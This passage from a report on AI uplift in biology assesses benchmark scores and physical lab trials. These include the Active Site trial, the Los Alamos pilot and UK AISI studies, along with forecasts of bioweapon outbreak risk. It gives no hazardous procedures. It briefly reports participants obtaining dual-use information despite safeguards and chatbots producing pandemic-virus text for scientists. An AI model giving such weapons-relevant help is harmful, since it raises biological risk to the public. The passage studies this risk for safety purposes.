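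The models alone usually did better than the novices who were using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2 percent by itself, almost twice the assisted novices' 25.3. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, it scored 60.5 percent and they scored 42.2. On the pathogen test, the novices scored 41.3 percent and the average model scored 41.1. The novices outscored the best model only on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by 27.8 percent to 21.1. Zhang and colleagues think this suggests that going back and forth with a model helps on less structured questions. Another possible explanation is that a few participants had found the exam's questions posted online, which led the researchers to stop that part early.

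So the models often had a better answer than the one the novice submitted, and misplaced doubt seems to be part of the reason. Of the participants with AI, 83.1 percent tried to verify the models' answers, and novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that beginners can't tell good advice from bad, and here they apparently lost marks by rejecting good advice. It would be risky to conclude that a novice at a bench should simply trust the model, because bad advice there has physical consequences. The novices also judged their own answers poorly. When they said they were completely certain, those with AI were right only about 45 percent of the time, and those without it about 35 percent.

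The study's most quoted finding about safeguards is weaker than its summary suggests. In the summary, 89.6 percent of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting dual-use information despite safeguards. In the underlying analysis, they gave no indication of difficulty, and people may not mention an obstacle unless asked. Some of the question sets also leave out overtly hazardous material, so the models may have had little reason to refuse.

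### Scores in late 2026

The models in that study are more than a year old. OpenAI ran four laboratory tests on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The expert mark in the table is the score OpenAI treats as a warning sign. For three of the tests, it is roughly the score that one expert in five exceeded. For the tacit knowledge test, it is the score that the experts' most common answers would earn.

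| Test (scores in percent) | Questions | Expert mark | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 31 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 54 | 41.4 | 45.4 |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80 | 63.3 | 90.0 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4 | 48.4 | 63.5 |

OpenAI describes only the first of these tests as including images, and none as including video. The scores therefore don't cover several things that a live camera assistant would have to do.

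The last column matters because Astra declines many of the questions. On the tacit knowledge test, it answered 38 of 60 questions correctly, or 63.3 percent. OpenAI also counts refusals as successes, which raises the score to 54, or 90 percent, so the model declined or sidestepped about 16 questions. If it would have failed all of those, it is well below the experts. Leaving them out gives 38 of 44, or 86 percent, which is above the experts. Counting refusals as successes gives a cautious upper limit, which is sensible for a safety decision but overstates the help an ordinary user would get.

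OpenAI thinks that its tacit knowledge test may be saturated, meaning that the leading models score too near the practical ceiling to be told apart, and that TroubleshootingBench may be close to it. The company is considering retiring both, which are the two tests it built specifically to capture know-how that people get from doing the work. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote out 52 protocols that they had used themselves, then wrote three questions about each by introducing a realistic mistake and describing the failure that followed. The models' high scores reflect only the tacit knowledge that scientists could put into written questions, and by definition much of it is hard to write down.

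Compared with experts, Astra did worst on ProtocolQA, where the task is to say how to fix a glaring error inserted into a well-known published protocol. A model that relied on remembered text should do better on published protocols than on unpublished ones, so this result counts against memorisation as the main explanation for Astra's high scores elsewhere. It also shows how much a result can depend on the particular set of questions, which a single score for "laboratory troubleshooting" would not show.

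SecureBio ran its own tests on a pre-release version of Astra, and OpenAI published the results. Astra scored 57.8 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test and 57.7 percent on a newer version, the highest scores SecureBio had seen on either. Scores on text-only tests have stopped rising. Astra scored 65.9 percent on the human pathogen test, compared with 66.5 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On World Class Biology, a set of open questions about rare expert knowledge, Astra scored 61.6 percent and Sol scored 67.6 percent. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of these percentages, so two models may have been scored on different questions, and small differences between them mean little.

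OpenAI treats Astra as having reached its High capability threshold for biology and chemistry, partly because of such scores, and says that physical trials may change that judgement. The figures don't show how Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon would do on the same questions. Comparing companies is also difficult because a score depends on which version of a model an evaluator tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has safeguards that block certain biology tasks, so a biology test of Fable would partly measure the safeguards.

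### From a prepared question to a working bench

Whoever writes a test item has already done some of the troubleshooting. In the yeast example, the evaluator chose the plate that had gone wrong, photographed it in good light and mentioned the patch. Questions in the Virology Capabilities Test give even more help, because virologists supplied the details. A beginner might not mention how long the plate stood open, not knowing that it matters. The UK AI Security Institute's novice-style wording reduces the problem, but its staff still chose what to show in the picture. Zhang and colleagues' novices were given expert-written questions and still did worse than the models alone. People who must first notice a problem and then describe it would probably do even worse.

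A photograph also leaves out what happened before it was taken. It may show mould on the second day, but not that someone left a lid open on the first. Models first beat experts on the Institute's photograph test in mid-2025. In Cong and colleagues' tests on video of real laboratory work, general models from about the same period were poor at finding errors. The comparison is loose because the two tests are marked differently and the Institute doesn't say which models it used. Still, it suggests that skill at interpreting a well-chosen photograph carries over poorly to watching someone work.

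Evaluators have good reasons to keep their questions secret, since some of the answers could help an attacker and a model that sees the questions in training may learn them. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys, and a few wrong keys would be hard to notice on a test where experts average 22 percent. The developers' reports don't make up for this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that all the reports it reviewed were weak on examples of test material and on details of the test conditions, such as prompts and tools. Some developers reported nothing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic published more than ten biology and chemistry tests for Claude 4 Opus, while DeepSeek published none for R1.

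There is much less evidence outside biology. OpenAI uses its biology scores as a proxy for chemistry because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. The Institute's written questions cover chemistry, and its image tests include glassware set-ups that a model might have to interpret. None of these tests includes a fuse box or a gas heater.

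## Do novices with AI help do better in a real laboratory?

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It was unclear whether a novice could use that ability at a lab bench, and researchers have published very few physical trials that test this. In the largest trial, novices with AI were no more likely to finish a demanding set of tasks than novices with the internet alone, although they probably did slightly better on some of the individual tasks.

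### How the Active Site trial worked

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025. It was a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people by chance to receive the thing being tested or not, so that researchers can attribute a difference in results to it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Righetti, one of the paper's two senior authors, made the earlier estimates about an "AI Lab Coach".

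The 153 participants came from the Boston area, and 81 percent of them were undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About half were in a biological field, so many had some familiarity with the subject but were beginners at lab work. Those who took a reasoning test averaged about 115, compared with a norm of 100. A less able or less educated group would probably have done worse, with or without AI.

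An independent statistician assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Both groups could use search engines, videos and online textbooks, and could read discussion forums but not post in them. The AI group could also use any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. At the start, these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end. The researchers supplied the participants' laptops and phones and blocked email and messaging on them. For the internet group, they also blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries on search pages. Four people in the internet group later admitted using AI at least once, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

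The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate models that label requests or answers as harmful and can block them. The AI group may therefore have received help that ordinary users of the same products would not get.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but no technical teaching. For each task, the researchers gave them a goal, a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory that included materials they didn't need. They had to find a method, choose the right materials and work out how to use the machines. They could try each task as often as they liked.

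The five tasks tested standard laboratory skills. The first was a warm-up in measuring out very small volumes of liquid. The next three, the core of the trial, were cell culture (keeping living cells healthy as they multiply), molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA) and producing a harmless virus that laboratories use as a tool. The last was measuring the amount of a particular RNA, a molecule related to DNA, in a sample. The core tasks represented the laboratory part of making a virus from its genetic sequence. For safety, the researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried out a whole project.

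The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from, because participants submitted samples under a code and two couriers mixed them before handing them on. The researchers also registered their main measure in advance, so they couldn't choose a more favourable one afterwards. These precautions matter more than usual because one of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, whose members might prefer a finding that their models give little dangerous help. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over how the trial was run.

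### What the results support

The main measure was the share of people who passed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6 percent). The table gives the results for each task. The last column is the AI group's pass rate divided by the internet group's, so 1 means no difference. The interval is the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well.

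| Task | Passed with AI (of 77) | Passed with internet alone (of 76) | Ratio (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 63 | 59 | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 53 | 42 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 12 | 14 | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 14 | 9 | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 8 | 5 | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

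The interval in the last row includes everything from AI cutting the pass rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by two and a half, so it doesn't rule out that AI helps. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary of the trial, notes that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

The reason is low statistical power: the trial had a poor chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants by assuming that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would finish the core tasks. They calculate that, with so few finishing in either group, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

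The nine finishers also seem to have been unusually capable people. If passing cloning were unrelated to passing virus production, about two people in each group would have passed both, but four did in one group and five in the other. Random assignment tends to balance the average ability of two large groups, but it can easily put one more highly capable person in one group than in the other, and here that would be enough to reverse the order.

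The result is more informative as a difference in percentage points. The AI group's rate was 1.4 points lower, with an interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. Righetti estimated the risk from AI that enables a further 10 percent of people with science or engineering degrees to do the laboratory part of building a virus. A ten-point rise is outside the trial's interval, which is some evidence that mid-2025 models didn't help novices that much within eight weeks. The comparison is rough, since most participants hadn't finished a degree and someone with a serious purpose could take longer than eight weeks. On the other hand, the participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the cloning task was simpler than real cloning often is.

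Cell culture gives the best evidence of a benefit. The pass rate was 68.8 percent with AI and 55.3 percent without it. If AI made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would occur by chance about six times in a hundred, just missing the usual cut-off of five. The researchers tested only for a benefit, which makes a positive finding easier to reach, and did not adjust for testing several tasks. But the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average, and its typical successful participant needed three attempts instead of four. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the pass rates were 79.7 percent with AI and 62.5 percent without it, a larger gap that met the cut-off.

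AI probably helped novices with cell culture. If the gap is real, about one in seven novices with AI access passed because of it. Access to AI was associated with 1.8 times the odds of passing, about the same as scoring one standard deviation higher on the reasoning test (1.9 times).

More than half the internet group learned cell culture without a mentor. This is surprising in itself, because cell culture requires clean technique and the ability to judge whether cells look healthy, skills that people are supposed to learn from a mentor. The result counts against the strongest claims about tacit knowledge, at least for a common technique with plenty of videos online.

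The AI group's lead in virus production is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants had to pass cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so more of the AI group got the chance. Of those who passed cell culture, about 26 percent of the AI group and 21 percent of the internet group went on to pass virus production, a much smaller gap than the ratio of 1.54 suggests. This comparison is also imperfect, because the people who passed cell culture were not a random selection. After the trial, the researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production to match what their own staff could achieve. They didn't yet know which results belonged to which group, so they shouldn't have been able to favour either one deliberately.

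Each comparison was too small to be conclusive, so Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that, for a typical task of this kind, AI multiplies a novice's chance of success by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 out of 100 novices would pass a task with the internet alone, the central estimate is that about 28 would pass with AI, with an interval from 15 to 52. In the model, the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5 percent, which leaves about one chance in seven that it makes no difference or makes success less likely.

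This result suggests a modest benefit. It makes a fivefold or tenfold benefit on such tasks very unlikely for those AI models, but it doesn't rule out a doubling. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial was over, and it treats five tasks as a fair sample of laboratory work in general. For the three core tasks together, the same statistical model estimates a ratio of 1.32, even though more people in the internet group finished them. The estimate favors AI because it draws on the separate tasks, where the AI group mostly did better.

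Hong and colleagues also looked at how far people got when they didn't finish. They divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, the share of people who reached the step was larger in the AI group. The exception was the final step of molecular cloning. Active Site's summary describes the same pattern but gives the count as 16 out of 17. The researchers estimated an 81 to 96 percent probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

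The 21 out of 22 result is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who reached the fifth step of a task also counted at the first four, so a few people who started well could put their group ahead at several steps. Some early steps were also easy to reach. Participants passed the first by reporting that they had started, and in three tasks they passed the second by requesting materials, even the wrong ones. In molecular cloning, the AI group made its first request sooner but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate as the internet group, because the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials.

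A stricter measure of partial progress is whether people reached a milestone, set relatively late in each task, that the researchers had registered in advance. In cell culture, 75 percent of the AI group and 65 percent of the internet group reached it. In cloning the figures were 29 and 24 percent, and in measuring RNA they were 18 and 9 percent. In virus production, ten people in each group reached it, although 14 people with AI passed the task, because the milestone and the final pass mark measured different things. The AI group did better in three of the four tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Together with the results for the 22 steps, these figures suggest that AI helped people to get started and to get somewhat further. Hong and colleagues think that with more time, more of this progress might have led to finished work, which is plausible, but nobody continued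 for long enough to show it.

The paper doesn't compare the groups' accidents or near misses, so it gives no evidence on whether AI guidance makes laboratory work safer or more dangerous for an honest beginner.

### What the participants did with cameras

Participants in the AI group could photograph their work and ask a model about it. Sixty percent uploaded at least one image. The true share may be higher, because the researchers could count uploads only to OpenAI's and Google's models. Claude produced about a quarter of all the AI text in the trial, but its records didn't include uploaded files.

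People who uploaded more images were no more likely to pass cell culture. Each additional standard deviation in the number of images was associated with 0.95 times the odds of success (interval 0.59 to 1.52). This does not support the expectation that photographs make a large difference, even though judging cells by eye is a central part of the task.

However, participants chose when to take pictures instead of being randomly assigned to use them, and a person whose cells look wrong has more reason to take one than a person whose cells are growing well. If photographs helped the people who were struggling, their pass rate might have ended up about the same as everyone else's, and these figures wouldn't show the benefit. To measure the value of a camera, researchers would have to give everyone AI and let only a random half send pictures.

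In the exit survey, both groups most often named YouTube as a helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The AI group could choose between models from three companies, which may have split its votes for AI, while YouTube had no close rival. According to the logs, the AI group used AI models more than any one website. Its members still watched videos of other people doing the work, even though they had some of the best models of the time. Between the second week and the eighth, they also became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

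Hong and colleagues report the use of written questions and uploaded images but give no figures for live video. Their study is safest to treat as a trial of a chatbot that accepts photographs, not of a live camera assistant.

### The Los Alamos pilot

The pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos was much smaller, with five people in each group. One group used OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and the other used the internet alone. Both groups had to get harmless laboratory bacteria to take up a piece of DNA and make a protein from it. The task took three days, and each day's work depended on success the day before.

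Three of the five people with AI finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. This is weak evidence that AI helped, because if it made no difference, chance alone would put at least three of the four people who finished in the AI group about one time in four. Five of the six people who failed, two with AI and three without, did so on the second day, when they had to grow the altered bacteria and switch on production of the protein.

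Participants who failed could try again. On the second attempt, two more people in the internet group finished, for a total of three, and one more in the AI group finished, for a total of four. The internet group's figures come from the paper's table of each participant's daily results. The paper's text also gives that group's total as three, but it reports only one more finisher on the second attempt, which would make two.

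Not everyone who finished all the steps produced the intended protein. When the researchers tested the finished samples, they found it in two from the internet group and three from the AI group. The groups differed by one person both in how many finished the steps and in how many produced the protein.

The second attempts are also hard to interpret because experts gave brief guidance to participants who got stuck. This was reasonable in a pilot meant to find out how such studies could work, but the final totals reflect the experts' help as well as the model's. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that the task was too easy to be a good test, since most people in the internet group could complete it. A trial can detect a benefit only if enough people fail without AI. Active Site had the opposite problem on its hardest measure, where almost everyone in both groups failed.

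### The assistant that saw a red button

The numbers from Los Alamos come from a text chatbot, although in early sessions the researchers gave volunteers a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and speech and could answer aloud. They expected untrained people to do better with spoken guidance than with written instructions, but most volunteers found the assistant distracting and ended up relying on text.

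Some participants complained that the assistant interrupted with questions too often, and some disliked its voice. Others had trouble placing the camera to give a good view of the bench. The assistant also explained the equipment poorly. It told participants to press red buttons that didn't exist, which the researchers came to call the "red-button" problem. These instructions caused substantial confusion, because a beginner who can't find the button can't tell whether the assistant is wrong or they are looking in the wrong place.

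The researchers therefore switched to o1 with typed questions, using a setting that let it research a subject at length before answering. This seemed to solve the equipment problem, but the answers were often so detailed that reading them slowed people down.

These are the only published observations of novices using a live camera assistant in a trial of this kind, and they are limited. The paper doesn't say how many volunteers or mistakes there were, and it doesn't compare the video assistant with the text version under the same conditions. The volunteers had only general instructions for using the system, and its interface was less polished than those of public products. The model is also old now. Its mistake about the red buttons involved objects that the camera could see, and a better model might not make it. A more knowledgeable model won't necessarily solve the problems of where to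 put the camera and how often to interrupt.

Romero-Severson and colleagues still believe that vision, video and speech will be essential to any AI "lab assistant" that is useful to people with little skill.

### The UK AI Security Institute's unpublished studies

The UK AI Security Institute has run its own wet-lab studies and reported a more worrying result. It describes the studies in two sentences of its trends report. It says that novices can succeed at hard wet-lab tasks when they have access to an AI model, and that those who interacted with the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed.

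The Institute doesn't say how many people took part, what the tasks were, which models they used or how many succeeded. It also doesn't say whether there was a comparison group without AI, and if there wasn't, the first finding can't show uplift. In the Active Site trial, 42 novices passed cell culture without AI, and a study that gave everyone AI would have counted such people as successes with AI.

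The second finding also has more than one possible explanation. The model may have helped the people who asked it more questions, or the most determined people may have both asked more and worked harder. People who got further would also have had more steps to ask about. Active Site looked for the same pattern and didn't clearly find it. In its trial, heavier AI use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of passing cell culture, but the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, which is wide enough to be consistent with the Institute's finding.

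Press coverage made the evidence sound stronger than it is. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that AI makes non-experts almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol, and that the Institute had tested this in a real laboratory. The figure comes from the Institute's study of written protocols, and its laboratory check didn't show that the non-experts could carry out the protocols.

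The Institute says it aims to publish more of its results on how people use models in the laboratory. The number of participants and the results of any comparison group would be the most useful details. Until it releases them, its two sentences are a reason to take the possibility of uplift seriously, but they can't be properly compared with a trial whose full methods are published.

### Whether anyone has repeated the trial with newer models

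No published physical trial appears to have tested novices using 2026 models, or compared people with and without live video. A small or little-noticed study could exist, and companies or governments may have run unpublished trials. Recent work still relies on the 2025 evidence. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, cites the 153-person trial for what AI adds to physical laboratory work. Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* calls it the largest study of its kind to date. The demonstration of the LabOS glasses was at a real bench, but its participants were junior scientists and it had no comparison group.

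In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) analyzed participants' conversations with the models in the earlier trial and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. They also report that 2026 models give more accurate advice. This could affect the results of a new trial, but no published experiment has had novices try to follow the better advice.

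The evidence from real laboratories therefore covers only models released by August 2025, partly because such studies are slow. Romero-Severson and colleagues estimate that one takes weeks to months to design, approve, run and interpret, which is too long to repeat for every new model. They suggest running one or more large trials to find the exact moments when AI help makes a difference. Evaluators could then recreate those moments in video, sound and text and use them to test each new model. Active Site says it is committed to repeating its trial and sees room to extend the method to people with more training and to practical chemistry skills.

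## Why do the tests and the trials disagree, and would live video change the result?

Access to AI more than tripled novices' accuracy on on-screen tasks in Zhang and colleagues' study. Hong and colleagues estimate that it raised a novice's chance of passing a typical hands-on laboratory task by about 40 percent. Both studies used many of the same 2025 models, so the difference must come from the tasks, how people used the answers, or chance.

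Chance explains part of the gap. To finish the core of the trial, a participant had to pass three tasks, and someone with an even chance at each would pass all three only one time in eight. So few people finished that the main result could have favored either group by chance. Far more people passed cell culture, so it gives a more reliable comparison. Participants with AI access had 1.8 times the odds of success at that task, compared with 4.16 times on screen. The ranges of uncertainty overlap a little, but chance alone would rarely produce so wide a gap.

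### Wrong answers that novices could not spot

The most informative evidence comes from molecular cloning, where people with AI did no better than people without it. Before starting at the bench, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and the right way to join them. This is desk work, which a language model should do well. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks to see what the 77 people with AI had used in their last attempt. Sixty had requested materials, and 56 of those requests were recorded as correct. But many people had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 33 used the right pieces, and four of those joined them the wrong way. Of the remaining 29, whose experiments could have worked, 12 succeeded.

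The success rate at the bench may therefore have been as high as 41 percent (12 of 29), rather than the apparent 21 percent (12 of 56). If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at that higher rate, about 25 would have passed, compared with 14 in the internet group. That is an upper limit, because the people who chose correctly were probably also better at the bench. The models often recommended the wrong pieces, so bad advice probably caused some of the failures that looked like a lack of hand skill.

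A specialist might notice an error that a beginner would miss. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026), which retells a feature in *Nature*, describes two biochemists who asked Google's Co-Scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses, for ways to attack a cancer protein. The system mistook the drug's target for the drug, and the biochemists spent almost an hour correcting it before it began work. A beginner would have let it run and received 108 strategies for the wrong problem.

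This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that novices who deferred to the models tended to score higher. Both results make sense if novices can't tell which answers are right. Deferring would then help them when the model is usually right, as on many of the screen tests, and hurt them when it is usually wrong, as it seems to have been on the cloning plan.

### Other explanations

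Novices may also not know what to ask or show. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models coped much worse than newer ones with poorly written questions, and most beginners write poor questions. In medicine, Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* reports that chatbots get near-perfect scores on licensing exams, yet a February 2026 study found them no better than an ordinary internet search. Participants' use of the models in the trial ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens, and heavier use did not reliably go with success. That counts against the idea that people just used AI too little, but it doesn't show whether they asked the right things.

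AI seemed to help most with cell culture, which depends heavily on clean technique and a trained eye, and least with cloning, where many people had already made mistakes in planning. These results only partly fit the idea that written advice conveys hand skills poorly. Hong and colleagues note that participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture. Hand skill still matters, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable cloning plan failed anyway. YouTube was popular in both groups, which suggests that people wanted to see the work done.

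The models used in the trials are partly out of date, since Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. But new models have not mastered laboratory judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to the older LAB-Bench, gave AI agents the records of real experiments up to a point where the laboratory had to choose its next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41 percent of the marking criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge. A novice usually can't supply such a hint the way an expert can. The score is rough because the test has only 20 tasks and gives marks for agreeing with what one laboratory decided.

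OpenAI used raw data for the 100 tasks in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* because older benchmarks, built from figures that scientists selected for publication, may miss the failed experiments and unclear images of ordinary work. Trained people have also noticed the gap between tests and trials. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but it helps them less in the laboratory.

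The best-supported explanation for the disagreement, at least for cloning, is that novices received wrong advice and couldn't recognise it. Better models would reduce this problem, but live video would do so only if the mistake was visible on camera.

### When corrections do harm

An assistant that watches for errors can also interrupt correct work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a task has 20 steps and a beginner has a 5 percent chance at each step of making an error that ruins the task. Without help, the beginner's chance of finishing is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent. The table shows how that chance changes with an assistant that catches half the errors in time but sometimes talks the user out of a step they would have done correctly.

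| Assistant | Chance of getting each step right | People who finish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 36% |
| Catches half the errors | 97.5% | 60% |
| Catches half, spoils 1% of correct steps | 96.6% | 50% |
| Catches half, spoils 2.6% of correct steps | 95.0% | 36% |

A false-correction rate of only 2.6 percent cancels the gain, because the beginner gets 19 steps right for each one they get wrong. This gives the assistant 19 chances to do harm for each chance to help. False corrections therefore matter as much as missed errors, and a developer who reports only the share of errors caught leaves out the harm the assistant does.

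An assistant that helps a beginner can hinder someone more skilled. A person who errs on 1 percent of steps has an 82 percent chance of finishing the task alone. That chance falls to 74 percent with an assistant that catches half of those errors but causes mistakes on 1 percent of the steps the person would have done correctly.

The calculation assumes that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at the next. Real errors cluster, because some people are careless throughout and one misunderstanding can spoil several steps. If half the beginners erred on 1 percent of steps and half on 9 percent, the average would still be 5 percent, but about 48 percent would finish unaided. The example also assumes that people obey every correction and can't start again. Ignoring half of the corrections reduces both the harm from false ones and the benefit from good ones.

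### The case for and against live video

Live video might change the result because many participants never sent the model a photograph, and with an always-on camera, a beginner doesn't need to know when to take one. The model could also detect a mistake as it happens, before the user has any reason to ask. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may need interfaces better suited to demonstration, such as augmented reality, which overlays instructions on what the wearer sees, as LabOS does. Such an interface could plausibly help more than text does in a task like cell culture, where a person can go wrong by touching the wrong surface.

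Sceptics can point to the imaginary red button at Los Alamos, and to the volunteers there who went back to typing. A spoken interruption distracts people from what their hands are doing when they most need to concentrate. Misplaced trust is also more dangerous with live guidance, because someone holding a pipette and listening to a confident voice may act on a wrong instruction without comparing it with another source, as a reader would have time to do.

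The recognition problem should shrink as models improve, and a well-designed assistant could interrupt less. Misplaced trust may be harder to fix, because people trust an assistant more as it becomes more reliable and so check it less when it is wrong. In the cloning task, a camera would have shown someone carefully mixing the wrong pieces of DNA. If the model had recommended those pieces, it would have had no basis for flagging the mistake. Live video is therefore likely to help most when the plan is sound but the person makes a mistake carrying it out, though whether it helps at all depends on how often the assistant's corrections are wrong.

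### What forecasters expected, and what they would fear

The trial's result surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts before the results came in. The median forecast was that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would finish all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent.

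Virologists overestimated novices the most, despite knowing the work. Their median forecasts were 30 and 40 percent, compared with 8 and 16 percent for superforecasters. There were only 17 virologists, so the difference between the groups is uncertain.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent, and it fell to 0.2 percent after they learned the trial's results. They then imagined a repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25 percent of the AI group finished and only 5 percent of the internet group did. In that scenario, their median estimate was 0.7 percent, about twice the original.

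A fivefold gain in laboratory success would only double the risk because part of the risk comes from accidents in existing laboratories, which helping novices hardly affects, and because an attacker would still have to obtain materials and turn a virus into a weapon. The median doesn't show how widely the forecasters disagreed. Before the trial, the middle half of their individual estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed after they saw the results and each other's answers, but that may be as much because they moved toward the group as because they knew more.

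The forecasters did not expect such uplift soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7 percent in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in 2030. However, they gave those figures before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how much of the failure in cloning preceded the bench work, which should raise the estimates.

### Lessons for the next trials

Four leading models came out while Active Site's trial was running. Since trials can't keep pace with releases, METR, where Righetti works, proposes running a separate series of trials about every six months. Evaluators could use the results to check the cheaper tests they run on each release. This plan works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards afterwards, and nobody can recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

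The trial cost $1.9 million, which by METR's figures is more than the Virology Capabilities Test ($0.4 million) but less than LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). It also took four people more than a year, and METR considers skilled staff, rather than money, the main shortage. METR warns that trials can underestimate what a model makes possible, because participants are still learning to use it and other companies have not yet built tools around it. It also wants developers to have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed, since good ones take months to build.

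The remaining lesson from METR is that someone must learn to test how much AI helps experts. Critics of the novice trial go further and say it tested the wrong people. They argue that specialists can extract a model's knowledge before novices can, so waiting for novices to succeed means noticing the danger late. Past attacks support their argument. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo put people with graduate degrees in charge of its biological programme, and US investigators concluded that a senior biodefence researcher sent the contaminated letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

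Untrained people may still pose the greater risk because there are far more of them. Suppose one person in a million would carry out a mass killing if they could. That is 300 people among 300 million Americans, but 0.2 among the 200,000 with a biology doctorate. A trained person would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed for the two groups to pose equal risk. The difference could be that large if a novice's chance of completing every stage is close to zero, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley believes, but this becomes less likely as models improve. People with some training who are stuck on one or two steps may deserve the most attention.

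The same distinction is at issue in a public dispute over what counts as help. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes more than a dozen chatbot conversations that biosecurity experts had shared. In one, Google's Deep Research gave a scientist 8,000 words on making a virus that had once caused a pandemic. He found errors but thought the text could still significantly help someone with bad intentions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the conversations lacked the detail needed to cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic sharply distinguished plausible-sounding text from what a person would need to act.

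The trial partly supports the developers where novices are concerned, because plausible advice with a wrong detail in it left many people stuck. An expert who can find the wrong detail might still use the rest. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert whom the newspaper consulted, said logistical answers could help skilled biologists refine a plan. The virologist Gustavo Palacios doubted that an amateur could build a virus but worried about experienced people. The Star also reports the arrest in India of a physician accused of trying to make a poison for an attack. An investigator said the physician had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches, though OpenAI replied that the information was already online. Neither side can settle the matter with transcripts of a model's answers, because they don't show what anyone managed to do with them.

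### A trial that would decide the matter

A trial to settle whether live video matters would need to randomly assign participants to four groups. The first would have only the internet. The second would also have a current AI model that accepts text and photographs, and the third would have the same model with a live camera, so that only the camera differs between those two groups. In the fourth, a human expert would watch through the camera and talk to the participant but never touch anything. This group would show how much of the difficulty comes from mistakes an observer could describe. If even the expert can't raise the pass rate, a model with the same view probably won't either.

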